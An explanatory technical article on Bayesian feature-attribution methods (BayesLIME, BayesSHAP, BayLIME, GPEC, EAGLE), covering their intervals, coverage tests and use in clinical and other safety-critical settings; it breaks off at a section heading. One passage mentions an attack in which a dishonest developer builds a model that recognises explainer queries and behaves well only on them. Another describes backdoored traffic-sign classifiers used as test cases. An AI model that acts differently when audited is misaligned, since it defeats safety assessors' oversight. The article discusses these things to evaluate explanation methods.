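# Bayesian explanation methods in safety-critical domains and the conditions that would justify their use

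## What a Bayesian explanation is and which uncertainty it reports

A Bayesian explanation is an account of which inputs drove an AI system's prediction and how uncertain that account is. It belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable. It gives a probability distribution for each input, rather than the single number that most explanation software returns, and a screen can show this distribution as a range or a shaded band.

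Researchers have proposed Bayesian explanations for medicine, electricity supply and automated driving, where someone may act on an explanation within minutes and a wrong action can kill. An ordinary explanation doesn't show that person how easily the answer could have come out differently. The range in a Bayesian explanation should show this, but whether it does depends on which kinds of variation it includes, and published methods differ considerably in which they include.

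### How software scores the inputs

Suppose a hospital alarm uses a model to estimate a hypothetical patient's risk of sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection. From the patient's measurements, the model estimates a risk of 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the average patient. Next to the alarm, the screen lists two reasons: the heart rate and the level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Lactate is a realistic choice because it ranked as the most influential input for one model in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, a comparison of machine-learning algorithms on intensive-care records.

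A feature attribution scores each input by how much it raised or lowered a prediction. When software computes these scores after training, for a model that is not interpretable on its own, they form a post-hoc explanation. Two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, appear throughout the literature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the model's outputs, and the weights on those inputs are the attributions. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction from a fairly large model took under three seconds on a laptop. The weighted sum is a straight-line approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no straight line will match the model if its outputs curve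 sharply even among records close to the patient's.

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide the gap between the prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The gap here is 0.40. Before any of the patient's measurements are revealed, the expected output is 0.10. Suppose revealing lactate alone raises it to 0.35, heart rate alone to 0.15, and both to 0.50. Lactate adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.35 if second, so its score is the average, 0.30. Heart rate adds 0.05 if first and 0.15 if second, so its score is 0.10. The two scores sum to 0.40. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this averaging rule makes the scores sum to the gap, gives a missing input a score of zero, and never lowers an input's score when the model changes so that the input contributes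 more.

The sum is easy to compute with two inputs, but with 20, an exact score for each input requires 524,288 combinations of the other inputs. Practical versions of SHAP therefore use a random sample of combinations.

Most models cannot run without a lactate value, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from other patients' records, known as background data. These values can come from any patient or only from patients with a similar heart rate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, point out that the two choices give the same scores only when the inputs are statistically independent, and lactate and heart rate are unlikely to be independent in very ill people. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also warn against reading an attribution as a cause. A score of 0.30 for lactate describes how the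 model's output depends on the lactate value, and it is not evidence that lowering the lactate would make the patient safer.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it closely matches what the model computes. A faithful explanation can therefore show that a model makes its predictions for bad reasons.

### From a number to a range

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of an unknown quantity before anyone looks at the data. Bayes's rule multiplies each value's prior probability by the probability of the data given that value, then rescales the results to sum to one. These updated probabilities are the posterior. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability, which means the quantity has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the data and the model's assumptions.

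In work on explanations, the posterior can describe two different unknowns, which causes much confusion. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, take the trained model as fixed and treat its attributions as the unknown. Their data are the model's outputs on altered copies of a record. They built Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP and tried them on records from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. For one person in the data, 100 altered copies gave attribution intervals that overlapped so heavily that no input was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, the intervals narrowed and one input clearly ranked first. Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in the attributions shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows.

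Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead place the posterior on the parameters that the model learns from its training data. They draw several plausible models from that posterior and explain the same prediction under each one. The resulting attributions form the explanation distribution, which they computed for a classifier of power-grid disturbances. Extra queries to any one model cannot reduce the part of the distribution's spread that comes from differences between models.

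So two displays labeled "95% interval" can show different kinds of uncertainty. The first shows how well the software has measured the attribution in the model it was given. The second shows how much the attribution depends on which of several plausible models the developers happened to get.

The usual test of an interval is its coverage, meaning how often it contains the value it is designed to contain, so that value needs to be stated. Chen and colleagues construct bands with known coverage for the next model drawn in the same way, but they caution that these bands are not calibrated against the explanation distribution that an exact posterior would give. *But Are You Sure?*, a paper on explanations as scientific evidence, shows with simulated data that a tight spread can mislead. The data came from a formula in which only the first of three inputs mattered, with a true weight of 1, and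 models fitted to 100 different subsamples consistently underestimated that weight. The paper also compares Bayesian intervals with two alternatives. Its frequentist intervals, which do not rely on a prior, came with strong guarantees but tended to be wider.

### Where the variation comes from

Explainer sampling uncertainty arises because LIME and SHAP query the model at random points. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) built artificial data in which they knew which inputs mattered for each case, then ran LIME 100 times on each of several cases. Different runs picked out different inputs. Querying the model at more points reduces this variation.

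More queries do not fix a poorly chosen setting, however. In the same experiment, LIME's default neighbourhood around each case was wide, and the method tended to pick inputs that mattered across the whole dataset rather than for the case at hand. For one case, Zhang and colleagues narrowed the neighbourhood by a factor of ten and recovered much of the right answer. More queries at the wide setting would presumably have made the wrong answer more stable without correcting it. LIME is not always unstable, though. On a model trained to imitate COMPAS scores, it kept selecting the same five inputs across 50 runs.

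Model uncertainty arises because several models can fit the training data about equally well. Two training runs on the same records, started from different random numbers, can produce equally accurate models that rely on different inputs.

Models also vary with their training data, so patients from another year or another hospital would have produced different models. A related problem is distribution shift, which occurs when the data encountered in use differ from the training data. Models trained on the same records may agree closely about a kind of patient that none of those records contained, but their agreement is then poor evidence that they are right.

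Input uncertainty comes from noisy measurements. A laboratory reading of lactate has an error margin, and so does a reading from a car's distance sensor in heavy rain. To see how this noise affects an explanation, an analyst can vary the input within its error margin and recompute the attribution each time. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of the field, describes this approach and notes that choosing a suitable margin is difficult.

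The choice of explanation method is a final source of uncertainty. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, typically over which inputs mattered most, how they ranked, or whether they raised or lowered the prediction. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed people either settling such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them. A credible interval around a SHAP score doesn't help with this problem because it describes only variation in SHAP scores. LIME's score may lie far outside the interval even when both methods are working correctly.

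*Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 92 papers, found that researchers had largely studied uncertainty from data, models, explanation methods and human users separately.

### Adding the variances

For two of the sources, explainer sampling and the model, a standard result called the law of total variance shows how the parts combine:

total variance = variance across models of the mean attribution + average variance of the explainer within a model

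Chen and colleagues state this rule for attributions. It holds when the explainer's random choices are independent of which model it is explaining, and when the variances are finite.

In the sepsis example, the hospital's developers might have three models that fit the training data equally well. With equal priors, each model has a posterior probability of one third. All three predict a risk of 0.50 for this patient and 0.10 for the average patient, so each model's SHAP scores for this patient must sum to 0.40.

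| Model | Mean attribution for lactate | Mean attribution for heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The mean for lactate across the models is 0.20. The three scores differ from it by 0.10, −0.10 and 0, so the variance across models is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.0067. Suppose the explainer's own variance within each model is 0.0004. The total is then about 0.0071, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.084. (Dividing by three treats A, B and C as the only candidates. If they are a sample from many more, statisticians would divide by two, and the total standard deviation rises to about 0.10.)

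Suppose the hospital installs model A and computes an interval on that model alone. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.0004, or 0.02, so the screen shows lactate at 0.30 with a 95% range of roughly 0.26 to 0.34. The other two models' answers both fall outside that range, and model B, which is just as accurate, puts heart rate first. Four times as many queries would cut the explainer's variance to 0.0001 and narrow the displayed range to 0.28 to 0.32, but the clinician would learn almost nothing more, because the total standard deviation would fall only from 0.084 to 0.082.

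The proportions in this example are made up, and they can be reversed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the two sources separately. They first retrained the model with the explainer's settings fixed, then kept the model and changed the explainer's sample of 100 background records. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, of 392 and 988 records, while the explainer caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. On one of the larger datasets, with one type of neural network, two runs of the explainer on the same trained model ranked different inputs first in 43% of comparisons. More computing would be worthwhile there, although a single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

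Hwang and colleagues also tested a way to stabilize the scores with little computation, by replacing the background records with a few cluster averages. Repeated runs then agreed much better with one another, but the scores often moved away from those computed on the full background data because the method had changed the quantity it was estimating.

Developers therefore have to measure both parts on their own data. One explanation per model is not enough because, as Chen and colleagues note for LIME, it captures the total variation but cannot separate the two parts. Separating them requires running the explainer several times on each of several models.

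The example also separates the uncertainty of an explanation from predictive uncertainty, which is the uncertainty in the model's output. Models A, B and C give exactly the same risk but differ threefold on lactate. Hwang and colleagues similarly found in real data that high-confidence predictions could still have unstable rankings of inputs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns of the reverse case, in which a neat explanation of a highly uncertain prediction may give users false confidence. The two kinds of uncertainty are sometimes related. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses the variance of attributions across a group of models to estimate which inputs make the prediction uncertain, and notes that the two kinds coincide only under specific constraints. A clinician cannot tell from a single shaded bar which kind it shows.

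### Safety-critical use, and three jobs for an explanation

The explanation literature tends to give examples of "safety-critical" uses instead of defining the term. *Uncertainty in XAI* lists self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and legal proceedings together as high-stakes and safety-critical. The term is more useful when limited to uses in which a wrong decision can injure or kill. That definition excludes refused loans, though they are serious, and it excludes the many experiments above that use credit and reoffending records. Those experiments are good evidence of how the methods behave, but they provide little evidence of what happens when a nurse or a grid operator relies on the result.

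In such settings people may want an explanation for three different jobs.

An explanation can serve as live advice to an operator, such as a clinician deciding how to respond to an alarm. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this use with a doctor who sees that a model predicts flu because of sneezing and a headache, despite the absence of fatigue, and who can compare those reasons with medical knowledge. The operator has little time and will not rerun anything. The main danger is over-reliance, which means following an AI system's output when it is wrong. A narrow range that reflects only the uncertainty from the explainer's sampling could plausibly make that worse.

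Before release, explanations can provide evidence for developers and safety assessors, who have weeks to work and can retrain the model and compare explanations across versions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Such a flaw can inflate a model's accuracy in testing, but it would be immediately obvious from a list of attributions. Such findings could go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. England's National Health Service already requires a safety case and a hazard log for health software, but according to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), existing frameworks offer no consistent way to build transparency and traceability into those documents.

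**Investigation after an accident.** Investigators want to know what a particular model computed on the day of the accident. Other models the developers might have trained don't matter for that question, so the uncertainty to reduce is the explainer's sampling uncertainty, provided someone kept the model version and the input data. Model uncertainty matters when investigators ask whether retraining would have prevented the accident. Investigators also face a difficulty that *Uncertainty in XAI* raises. An explanation that looks unreasonable may mean that the model reasoned badly or that the explanation method failed, and they cannot always tell which by visual inspection.

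### What is in use today

A brief search of medical systems and commercial explanation tools found no product in use that shows users intervals on attributions. The search did not cover power grids or vehicles, so an example may exist there.

The closest examples each fall short in a different way. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* reports a sepsis model that runs hourly in a hospital's electronic record system. Its developers used SHAP to interpret the predictions, and they describe the working system as providing risk scores, hourly alerts and a dashboard. The documentation for Fiddler, a commercial platform for monitoring and explaining models, describes a display with one coloured bar per input, blue for inputs that raise the prediction and red for those that lower it. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022), researchers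 showed clinicians trial displays for a model that predicts cardiac arrest within the next ten minutes, but the model was not yet in clinical use.

Förster and colleagues found that most widely used explanation methods give only point estimates, and Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that current medical AI does not communicate uncertainty in a way that matches how clinicians reason. There is also little evidence from practice on the alarms themselves, with or without explanations. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review of emergency care, covered 11 studies, and only three of them measured real patients' outcomes or treatment once the alerts were in use.

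## BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and BayLIME: intervals around a local explanation

In 2020, two research groups independently rebuilt LIME as a Bayesian regression. Slack and colleagues used the regression in BayesLIME to put an interval around each attribution, and developed a SHAP counterpart, BayesSHAP. The other group's BayLIME uses the prior to add outside knowledge about the model. All three methods explain one prediction of one trained model, so their intervals leave out the variance between equally accurate models. Later methods reuse the same regression and have several of the same weaknesses.

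### The regression, step by step

For the hypothetical sepsis patient, BayesLIME starts from the same inputs as LIME: N altered copies of the record, the model's output y for each copy, and a proximity weight π(x) that is larger for copies closer to the original record. A row x of ones and zeros records which measurements each copy keeps and which the software replaced at random.

At this point LIME would fit a single weighted sum. BayesLIME instead assumes that the outputs arose in the following way:

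y = φ·x + ε

ε ~ Normal(0, σ²/π(x))

φ ~ Normal(0, σ²I)

σ² ~ scaled inverse-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

The list φ holds the attributions, one weight per input. The error ε is the gap between the weighted sum and the model's actual output. Its variance is smaller for copies with a high proximity weight, so the fit has to be closest near the patient. The last two lines are priors. One centres every attribution on zero and uses the identity matrix I to treat the inputs alike and as independent. The other describes how large the gaps are likely to be, where σ₀² is a guess at their variance and n₀ is the weight given to that guess, measured in queries. Slack and colleagues set both to about one millionth, so this prior has almost no influence.

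With these choices the posterior has an exact formula. If X is the table of all the rows x and D is a diagonal matrix of the proximity weights, then:

V = (XᵀDX + I)⁻¹

posterior mean of φ = V XᵀD y

posterior covariance of φ, given σ² = σ²V

The data also update σ². Its posterior centres on (n₀σ₀² + Ns²) ÷ (n₀ + N), where s² is roughly the average squared gap, weighted by proximity. The software draws many values of φ from the posterior and, for each input, reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the draws. This requires no more queries than LIME.

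BayesSHAP follows the same steps with a different proximity weight. It builds on KernelSHAP, which computes SHAP scores with a weighted regression. For a copy that keeps k of the d inputs, the weight is (d − 1) ÷ [C × k × (d − k)], where C is the number of ways to choose k inputs from d. With four inputs, a copy that keeps one or three gets a weight of 0.25, while a copy that keeps two gets 0.125.

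The posterior mean is identical to the score that LIME or KernelSHAP would compute from the same perturbed copies of the input. The Bayesian versions therefore add an interval around the original score without changing it, so they keep any faults it has.

Slack and colleagues also report the error term separately. Its posterior is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, and they score the whole explanation by the curve's height at zero. A tall, narrow curve means that the weighted sum closely approximates the model around this patient.

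### Narrow intervals around poor explanations

More queries shrink the uncertainty in the attributions towards zero, but Slack and colleagues prove that the variance of the error term converges to the squared bias of the straight-line approximation. V shrinks towards zero because the entries of XᵀDX grow in proportion to N. But s² is an average, and more queries don't reduce an average gap that comes from the shape of the model.

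Suppose a different sepsis model raises the alarm only when lactate and heart rate are both abnormal. It gives a risk of 0.50 for the patient's real record and 0.10 if the software replaces either measurement or both. If all copies have equal weight, the best-fitting attribution is 0.20 for lactate and 0.20 for heart rate.

| Measurements kept | Model's output | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.00 |
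| Lactate only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Heart rate only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The weighted sum is wrong by 0.10 in every row. Replacing this patient's lactate value lowers the risk by 0.40, and replacing it for a patient with a normal heart rate makes no difference. Yet the 95% interval for lactate narrows from roughly 0.16 to 0.24 after 100 queries to about 0.196 to 0.204 after 10,000, so a clinician would reasonably conclude that lactate contributes 0.20 and that the estimate is very precise. Only the error term reveals the problem, because its typical size stays at 0.10 however long the software runs.

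Slack and colleagues acknowledge this limit for models whose outputs curve sharply near the case. If a display shows an interval without a measure of fit, readers cannot detect this failure, and running more queries makes the display look more convincing.

They also expect their methods to remain vulnerable to a known attack on LIME and SHAP. The altered copies that these methods feed to the model often look unlike real records, so a dishonest developer can build a model that recognizes them and behaves well only on them. A narrow interval doesn't protect a safety assessor who receives such a model from a supplier.

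### How many queries a given width needs

LIME and KernelSHAP give no guidance on how many altered copies to make. Slack and colleagues use the posterior to estimate the number. After S initial queries, the number still needed is:

G = 4s² ÷ [p × (W/z)²] − S

Here p is the mean proximity weight, W is the requested width, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 4 appears because the software keeps each input with probability one half. The one-or-zero variable that records whether an input is kept therefore has a variance of one quarter, which makes the variance of each attribution about 4s²/(pN).

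Suppose 100 initial queries give s² = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and the developers ask for W = 0.1. Then W/z is about 0.051 and the total requirement is about 307 queries, so the software must run about 207 more. Halving W to 0.05 quadruples the total to about 1,229, which is about 1,129 beyond the initial 100.

Slack and colleagues describe W as the maximum width of the credible interval, but their derivation sets W equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width. A hospital that wants an interval 0.1 wide should therefore set W to 0.05, which requires the 1,129 extra queries rather than the 207.

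The formula also shows how a poor explanation can look as precise as a good one. If the weighted sum fitted ten times better, with s² = 0.01, reaching W = 0.1 would take only about 31 queries in total, fewer than the software has already run. The badly fitting explanation takes more computing time, but once the software has finished, both explanations have intervals of the same width.

The number of extra queries needed to reach a requested interval width varies a good deal from case to case. In a test on images of the handwritten digit 4, with 200 initial queries, the estimate ranged from 200 to 5,000 extra queries at the loosest setting and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. When Slack and colleagues ran the estimated number, the widths were close to those they had requested. A bedside alarm with a fixed response time could not provide the same width for every patient, so it would have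 to show wider intervals for some of them or leave the attributions out.

Slack and colleagues added focused sampling to reduce the number of queries. It more often selects altered copies for which the current fit's predictions are least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling needed 300 queries to come within a set distance of the explanation obtained with 10,000, while random sampling needed more than 450.

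### What the validation tested

Slack and colleagues checked coverage on the COMPAS records, 1,000 loan applications, handwritten digits and photographs. They computed 95% intervals from 100 queries and counted how often each interval contained the attribution that the same method gave with 10,000 queries. Across the datasets and image classes, the proportion ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP.

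The paper describes both BayesLIME and BayesSHAP as well calibrated. That is fair for BayesLIME but generous for BayesSHAP on tabular data, the type tested that most resembles a patient's chart. BayesSHAP's intervals missed 12.1% of the time on COMPAS and 10.4% on the loan data, more than twice the stated 5%.

A more basic limit is that the test cannot show whether the long run describes the model well. The 10,000-query value comes from the same straight-line fit in the same neighbourhood, so the test only shows whether a short run of the method agrees with a long one. In the example above, the long run would settle on 0.20 for lactate, and an interval around 0.20 would count as a success. Developers can still use the test before release, since it needs only computing time and would catch faults in the interval calculation.

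In a smaller experiment with a known answer, Slack and colleagues wrote a function of two variables that was linear in each quadrant, with different coefficients in each, and compared BayesLIME's attributions with those coefficients. Explanations with narrower intervals were closer to the truth. This is encouraging, but a function that is exactly linear within each quadrant suits the method, and the experiment did not measure coverage.

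The only evidence involving people is a study with 31 students and researchers who had a background in computer science. They were asked to name the handwritten digits in 15 images after the parts that an explanation ranked as most important had been hidden. Hiding the parts chosen by a good explanation should make the digit harder to name. Participants were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME, a modest difference that was statistically significant in a one-sided test.

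The researchers generated explanations with various numbers of queries and picked the best one for each image, using the error score for BayesLIME and a standard measure of fit for LIME. The result therefore supports using the error score in software that chooses between explanations. Nobody in the study had to read an interval, so the experiment didn't test how people read uncertain explanations.

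### Adding prior knowledge: BayLIME

When time is short, LIME may not be able to run enough queries to give a stable explanation. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed this with a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. A 20-second limit on their laptop allowed about 100 queries to an image classifier, and three runs of LIME gave noticeably different explanations. Their method, published in 2021 at a conference on uncertainty in AI, compensates for the missing queries with information from other sources.

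BayesLIME's prior centres each attribution on zero. BayLIME lets the user supply a different centre, μ₀, and a strength, λ. For a single standardized input and a constant proximity weight w, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

attribution = [λ × μ₀ + αwn × β] ÷ (λ + αwn)

Here n is the number of new queries, β is the attribution that those queries alone would give, and α is the precision of the fit (one divided by the variance of the error). The estimate depends mostly on the prior when there are few queries and approaches β as n grows.

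Zhao and colleagues tried three sources for the prior:

- explanations of similar cases;
- Grad-CAM, a method that explains image classifiers by using their internal gradients;
- the results of verification and validation, the engineering checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose.

The last of these is attractive for safety-critical work because developers have to carry out these checks anyway and could reuse the results.

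To test consistency, Zhao and colleagues took priors from similar cases and repeated each explanation 200 times on house-price data. With fewer than about 200 queries, LIME's rankings agreed poorly across repeats. BayLIME's agreed much better, but only with an informative prior. Without one, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME, so the Bayesian method alone did not improve stability. Robustness to neighbourhood size also improved only with an informative prior, which clearly reduced the differences between explanations across 5,000 random pairs of neighbourhood settings.

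These two results are weaker evidence than they look. The prior doesn't depend on the random copies or the neighbourhood, so mixing it in is bound to reduce the variation from both. An explainer that always returned the prior, whatever the model did, would get a perfect score on each test. In some of the experiments, consistency fell at first as the number of queries rose, because evidence from the model began to displace the fixed prior.

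Fidelity, Zhao and colleagues' term for faithfulness, is the more informative test. With Grad-CAM as the prior, they removed the highest-ranked parts of an image to see how quickly the classifier's confidence fell, then reversed the test by adding parts back. Across 1,000 images for each number of queries, BayLIME did better than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM with roughly 100 to 400 queries. Its advantage over LIME faded with more queries.

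They also tested two traffic-sign classifiers with planted backdoors, which are hidden flaws that cause a wrong answer whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image. The right explanation is known because the trigger causes the error. The prior came from Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such triggers. They scored the overlap between the highlighted area and the true trigger from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over 500 images.

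| Method | Overlap on BadNet | Overlap on TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME's gains over LIME are small but consistent. On BadNet, the prior helped even though it had no overlap with the trigger, because the area it marked was close by. On a second measure, the average distance from the trigger, Neural Cleanse alone beat BayLIME on both classifiers. The better choice therefore depends on what an investigator needs, and someone looking for the general location of a flaw would have done better with Neural Cleanse alone.

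None of these experiments tested BayLIME's intervals. Zhao and colleagues left the use of the posterior's spread to future work.

### When the prior decides the answer

A strong prior can determine the explanation before the software has learned much about the model. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection and accept that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that a prior is evidence like any other, and that discarding evidence without a sound reason is unwise. They also rule out choosing a prior because the resulting explanation looks good to users.

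Their formula can show how much a mistaken prior changes an attribution. Suppose 100 queries alone give lactate an attribution of 0.30, while a mistaken prior puts it at 0.05. In this example, α = 10, w = 0.5, and the prior's strength is measured by the number of queries it is equivalent to.

| Prior's strength, in queries | Attribution for lactate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
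| 100 | 0.175 | 0.11 to 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

With the strongest prior, the attribution falls by two thirds, and the interval becomes less than half as wide and excludes the value that the queries support. When λ and α are fixed in advance, the width depends only on the total count of real and imaginary queries, so it stays the same even if the prior flatly contradicts the model. The strongest setting has a ratio of λ to α of 200, which Zhao and colleagues used in their own consistency experiments, so it is not extreme.

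More queries would eventually correct the error, returning the attribution to about 0.29 after 10,000. But BayLIME is meant for situations in which there is no time for that many queries, so developers would have little opportunity to check the prior in the cases where it influences the attribution most.

Setting the prior's strength is also difficult. For Grad-CAM priors, Zhao and colleagues calculated λ from the dimensions of the network's layers, without considering how reliable Grad-CAM was for that network. They got a λ of 64 for ResNet-50 and 54.8 for Inception V3, although Grad-CAM's explanations were noticeably worse on ResNet-50.

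Slack and colleagues provide some evidence on how strong priors affect coverage. They tested 25 combinations of n₀ and σ₀² on images of the digit 4. Coverage stayed close to 95% when the prior was weak. It fell to 72.2% when the prior counted as much as 100 queries and assumed almost no error, because the intervals became too narrow. In nine combinations coverage was 100%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. Slack and colleagues accept in their main text that strong priors make calibration worse, although they describe the method as generally robust to these settings.

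However, that experiment concerns a prior on the size of the error, not the prior on the attributions that the objection to BayLIME is about. The closest test of a prior on attributions is in *But Are You Sure?*, which applies Bayesian regression to a different unknown.

### Intervals for the process behind the data

A doctor may care more about how lactate and sepsis are related in patients than about what one model computes. *But Are You Sure?* (2023) constructs intervals for studying such relationships. Its target is the explanation that the best possible model in the chosen family would give. If the family can represent the process that generated the data, that process is the best possible model.

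The Bayesian version draws models from the posterior, explains each one, and takes a range from the resulting attributions. This requires exact draws from the posterior, which are rarely available for neural networks. A second version therefore uses conformal inference, which sets the width of an interval from errors observed on calibration cases. It draws artificial "true" models from the prior, simulates a dataset from each, trains a new model on that dataset, and records how far the trained model's explanation is from the true one. A high percentile of those errors sets the width. A third version uses no prior and collects the most extreme explanations among all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

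In simulations with three inputs, two of them almost perfectly correlated, the usual practice of refitting the model many times gave ranges that contained the true attribution only 51% of the time. The Bayesian intervals contained it 95% of the time and the conformal ones 96%. The version without a prior reached 100%, but its intervals were about four times as wide.

The authors then changed the true models so that their weights centred on one, while the prior still centred them on zero. Coverage of the Bayesian intervals fell from 95% to 75%, but the intervals became slightly narrower, so they would have looked more precise to a reader even though they were less reliable. The conformal intervals became a little wider and covered 99%, which was more cautious than necessary but safe in this test.

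This supports the objection to BayLIME, though the data here were simulated records, not queries to a trained model. It also suggests a reasonable safeguard for developers who use an informative prior. They can compute the attribution with and without the prior, and treat a large difference as a reason to run more queries or withhold the explanation.

What an interval estimates also needs to match its use. An interval for the process behind the data suits a research team studying sepsis, but not an accident investigator, who needs to know what the installed model computed.

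### Complicated decision boundaries

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP explain one record at a time, so their intervals give little indication of whether a nearly identical patient would receive a different explanation. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and receive the same prediction. If the decision boundary (the line where the model changes its answer) is jagged near these patients, cholesterol may be the top reason for one patient's prediction and sodium for the other's.

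Their method, GPEC, treats this as a separate source of uncertainty. It first finds points on the decision boundary and measures the distances between them along the boundary, which are longer than straight-line distances where the boundary winds. GPEC treats two records as similar when the boundary points near them are close by this measure. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at a new point from the values at similar points, then predicts the new patient's attributions from those of other records. Where the boundary winds, other records are less informative and the variance of the prediction rises. The explainer's own sampling noise enters as a separate term, which BayesLIME or BayesSHAP can supply.

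On maps of several two-input problems, GPEC's uncertainty was high near complicated parts of the decision boundary, while BayesLIME's and BayesSHAP's was nearly uniform. Hill and colleagues also trained models with increasing penalties for complexity, which should smooth the boundary. On census records, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 1.57 to 1.16, while BayesSHAP's stayed at 0.037. The contrast was less clear on three image collections. As the models became simpler, BayesLIME's uncertainty also fell sharply on two of them, and GPEC's barely changed on the third.

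Speed may be GPEC's main attraction for safety-critical use. Once trained, it produced uncertainty estimates for 100 census records in 0.11 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. For 100 images of digits, GPEC took about 13 seconds and BayesSHAP nearly 12 hours. However, locating the decision boundary during training is slow and approximate, and the method works only for classifiers.

GPEC's output also differs in kind from a credible interval for a LIME score. The trained model is fixed, so the complexity of its boundary doesn't depend on anyone's uncertainty about it. A high value is best read as a warning that a small error in a laboratory reading could change the explanation. The value also depends on two tuning settings, and the experiments tested whether it varies with the complexity of the boundary, not whether intervals built from it have the right coverage. GPEC seems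 better suited to flagging doubtful explanations than to producing 95% intervals.

### Choosing better queries

The most recent of these methods returns to the original regression and tries to get more from each query. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, call it EAGLE. It selects the altered copies that should reduce uncertainty about the attributions the most, which it finds by maximizing:

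π(x) × xᵀVx

The second factor measures the current fit's uncertainty about the weighted sum for that copy. BayesLIME's focused sampling ranks candidates by this factor without the proximity weight, so it can query distant copies that have little weight in the fit.

Chugh and colleagues compared EAGLE with BayesLIME on six tabular and image datasets. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the region of plausible attributions as much as BayesLIME did with 500, or 22% to 38% fewer. Its top five inputs were also more consistent across repeated runs. On the loan data, for example, their average overlap was 0.78 for EAGLE and 0.63 for BayesLIME, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some non-Bayesian methods were more stable on particular datasets. With 500 queries on COMPAS, an explanation took about 8 seconds with EAGLE, 15 with BayesLIME and 0.1 with ordinary LIME. When the model itself is fast, running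 LIME's random queries for longer may take less time to give a stable answer.

The first of these measures is limited because the formula for V contains the altered copies and their weights but not the model's outputs. The region's size relative to the prior would therefore be the same whether the model followed a straight line exactly or behaved like the alarm that needs both lactate and heart rate to be abnormal. The measure also improved when Chugh and colleagues merely strengthened the prior, even at a setting where the signs and rankings of the attributions were becoming less consistent on three of the four tabular datasets.

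In examples from loan and census data, EAGLE's 90% intervals were also the narrowest of the three Bayesian methods compared. But Chugh and colleagues report only the width of the intervals, not how often they contain the right value, so there is no evidence yet that EAGLE's intervals contain it more often than the other methods' intervals do. The paper's mathematical guarantee on the error of the attributions does not provide this evidence, because it assumes that the model's outputs follow a weighted sum plus random noise.

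The coverage test is useful because the line that best fits a nonlinear model depends on where the queries fall. In the alarm example, random sampling keeps both measurements in a quarter of the copies, and the attribution for lactate settles at 0.20. If a selection rule kept both in half of the copies and divided the rest equally among the other combinations, the attribution would settle at about 0.23. With enough queries, the interval around 0.23 would exclude 0.20, and a narrower interval would exclude it after fewer queries.

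Slack and colleagues looked for this kind of drift in focused sampling and found little. After about 1,000 queries on the bulldog photographs, the attributions differed from those produced by random sampling by a total of about 0.06 across all the inputs. It would be simple to run the same comparison for EAGLE and to count how often its 90% intervals contain the long-run value. Developers should do both on their own model before they treat the narrower interval as an improvement.

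## Explanation bands for a power-grid disturbance classifier

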